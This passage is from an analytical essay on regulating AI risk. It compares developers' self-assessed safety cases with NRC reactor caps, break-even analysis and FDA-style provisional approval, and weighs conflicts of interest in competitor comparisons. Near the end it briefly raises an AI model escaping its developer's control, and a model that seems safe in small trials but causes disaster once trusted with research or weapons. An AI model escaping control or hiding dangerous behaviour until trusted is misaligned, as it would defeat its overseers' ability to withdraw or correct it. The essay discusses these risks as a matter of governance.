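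The main obstacle is that the assessor has a stake in the answer. In the worked decision, the developer estimated its own risk at 2 points and its rival's at 4. If it underestimated its own risk by 1 point and overestimated its rival's by 1 point, both are really 3. It would then have to displace all of its rival's risk to break even, even before allowing for haste. A drug company has a similar interest in its own product, but the FDA makes the decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors. They are more independent than the managers who wrote the report, but they don't represent the rivals or the public.

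### Caps and running totals

A cap could limit the risk that one AI model adds, the total risk, or both, as the NRC does for reactors. The NRC can do this because it uses risk models to produce a numerical estimate for each plant. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, requires stronger safeguards. A clear threshold is a workable substitute, but two AI models with the same capability can carry very different risks.

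The NRC's limits also become stricter when a plant is already dangerous. Clauses that let a developer match its rivals do the opposite, allowing weaker safeguards when the rivals' models are more dangerous. A developer that claims to displace a rival's risk also relies on the kind of uncertain offset that the NRC distrusts, and the offset would occur at a company the developer doesn't control.

The risk that matters is the total from all developers, which none of them can measure or limit alone. Anthropic accepts that the best way to apply its recommendations to the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

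Cumulative tracking is easier to start, because a developer can do it for its own models without waiting for a regulator. The developer would choose a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and report each new model's effect relative to both that baseline and the previous model. For the tenth model in the earlier example, it would report 5 points relative to the baseline as well as 0.5 relative to the ninth model. It would have to keep some of its tests comparable from year to year, which is difficult once models pass the old tests easily or recognise them. The total would also be only as accurate as the estimates in it. But even a record in words would show whether a risk had gone from "very low" to "low" over several reports.

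### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis transfers best to AI because it shows which unknown matters before anyone has estimated it. In the worked decision, the developer must displace half of its rival's risk to break even. People can agree on that threshold even if they disagree about whether the developer will meet it.

If the developer adds 2 points of risk and its rival would create only 1.5, even displacing the rival entirely would not justify the project on these grounds. The developer would have to show that it also lowers risk in some other way. By contrast, a project that adds 0.1 points when its rival would create 4 needs to displace only 2.5 percent of the rival's risk to break even.

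Between those extremes, the method may not settle the disagreement. The break-even chance of a smallpox attack was useful to officials only if they could say whether the real chance was higher or lower. A developer may think it displaces 70 percent of its rival's risk while a critic thinks it displaces 10 percent, and no past catastrophe can show who is right. The developer can still say in advance what would change its mind. For example, if its case depends on rivals copying its safeguards, it could name the safeguards and a date by which it expects rivals to copy them.

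### Provisional approval

A drug regulator can approve a drug early if it can withdraw the drug quickly. Similarly, a company that runs a model on its own computers can release it to a small group, watch for misuse, and shut off access if something goes wrong. For scams, bad medical advice and many kinds of hacking, this is a good way to learn while limiting harm.

It works much less well for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't recall them, so the time needed to withdraw a bad model is effectively unlimited. A developer can still offer the model on its own computers first and publish the weights only if the trial goes well.

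A small trial is also useful only if it can reveal the danger that matters. A model with a few thousand users may behave well because nobody has yet trusted it with anything important. If it would cause a disaster only after companies let it run their research or governments let it control weapons, the trial provides little evidence about that risk. Some of the danger comes before release, because developers use their strongest models internally to help build the next ones.

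A model that escaped its developer's control might be impossible to withdraw. For losses like that, the developer needs most of the evidence before the trial begins.
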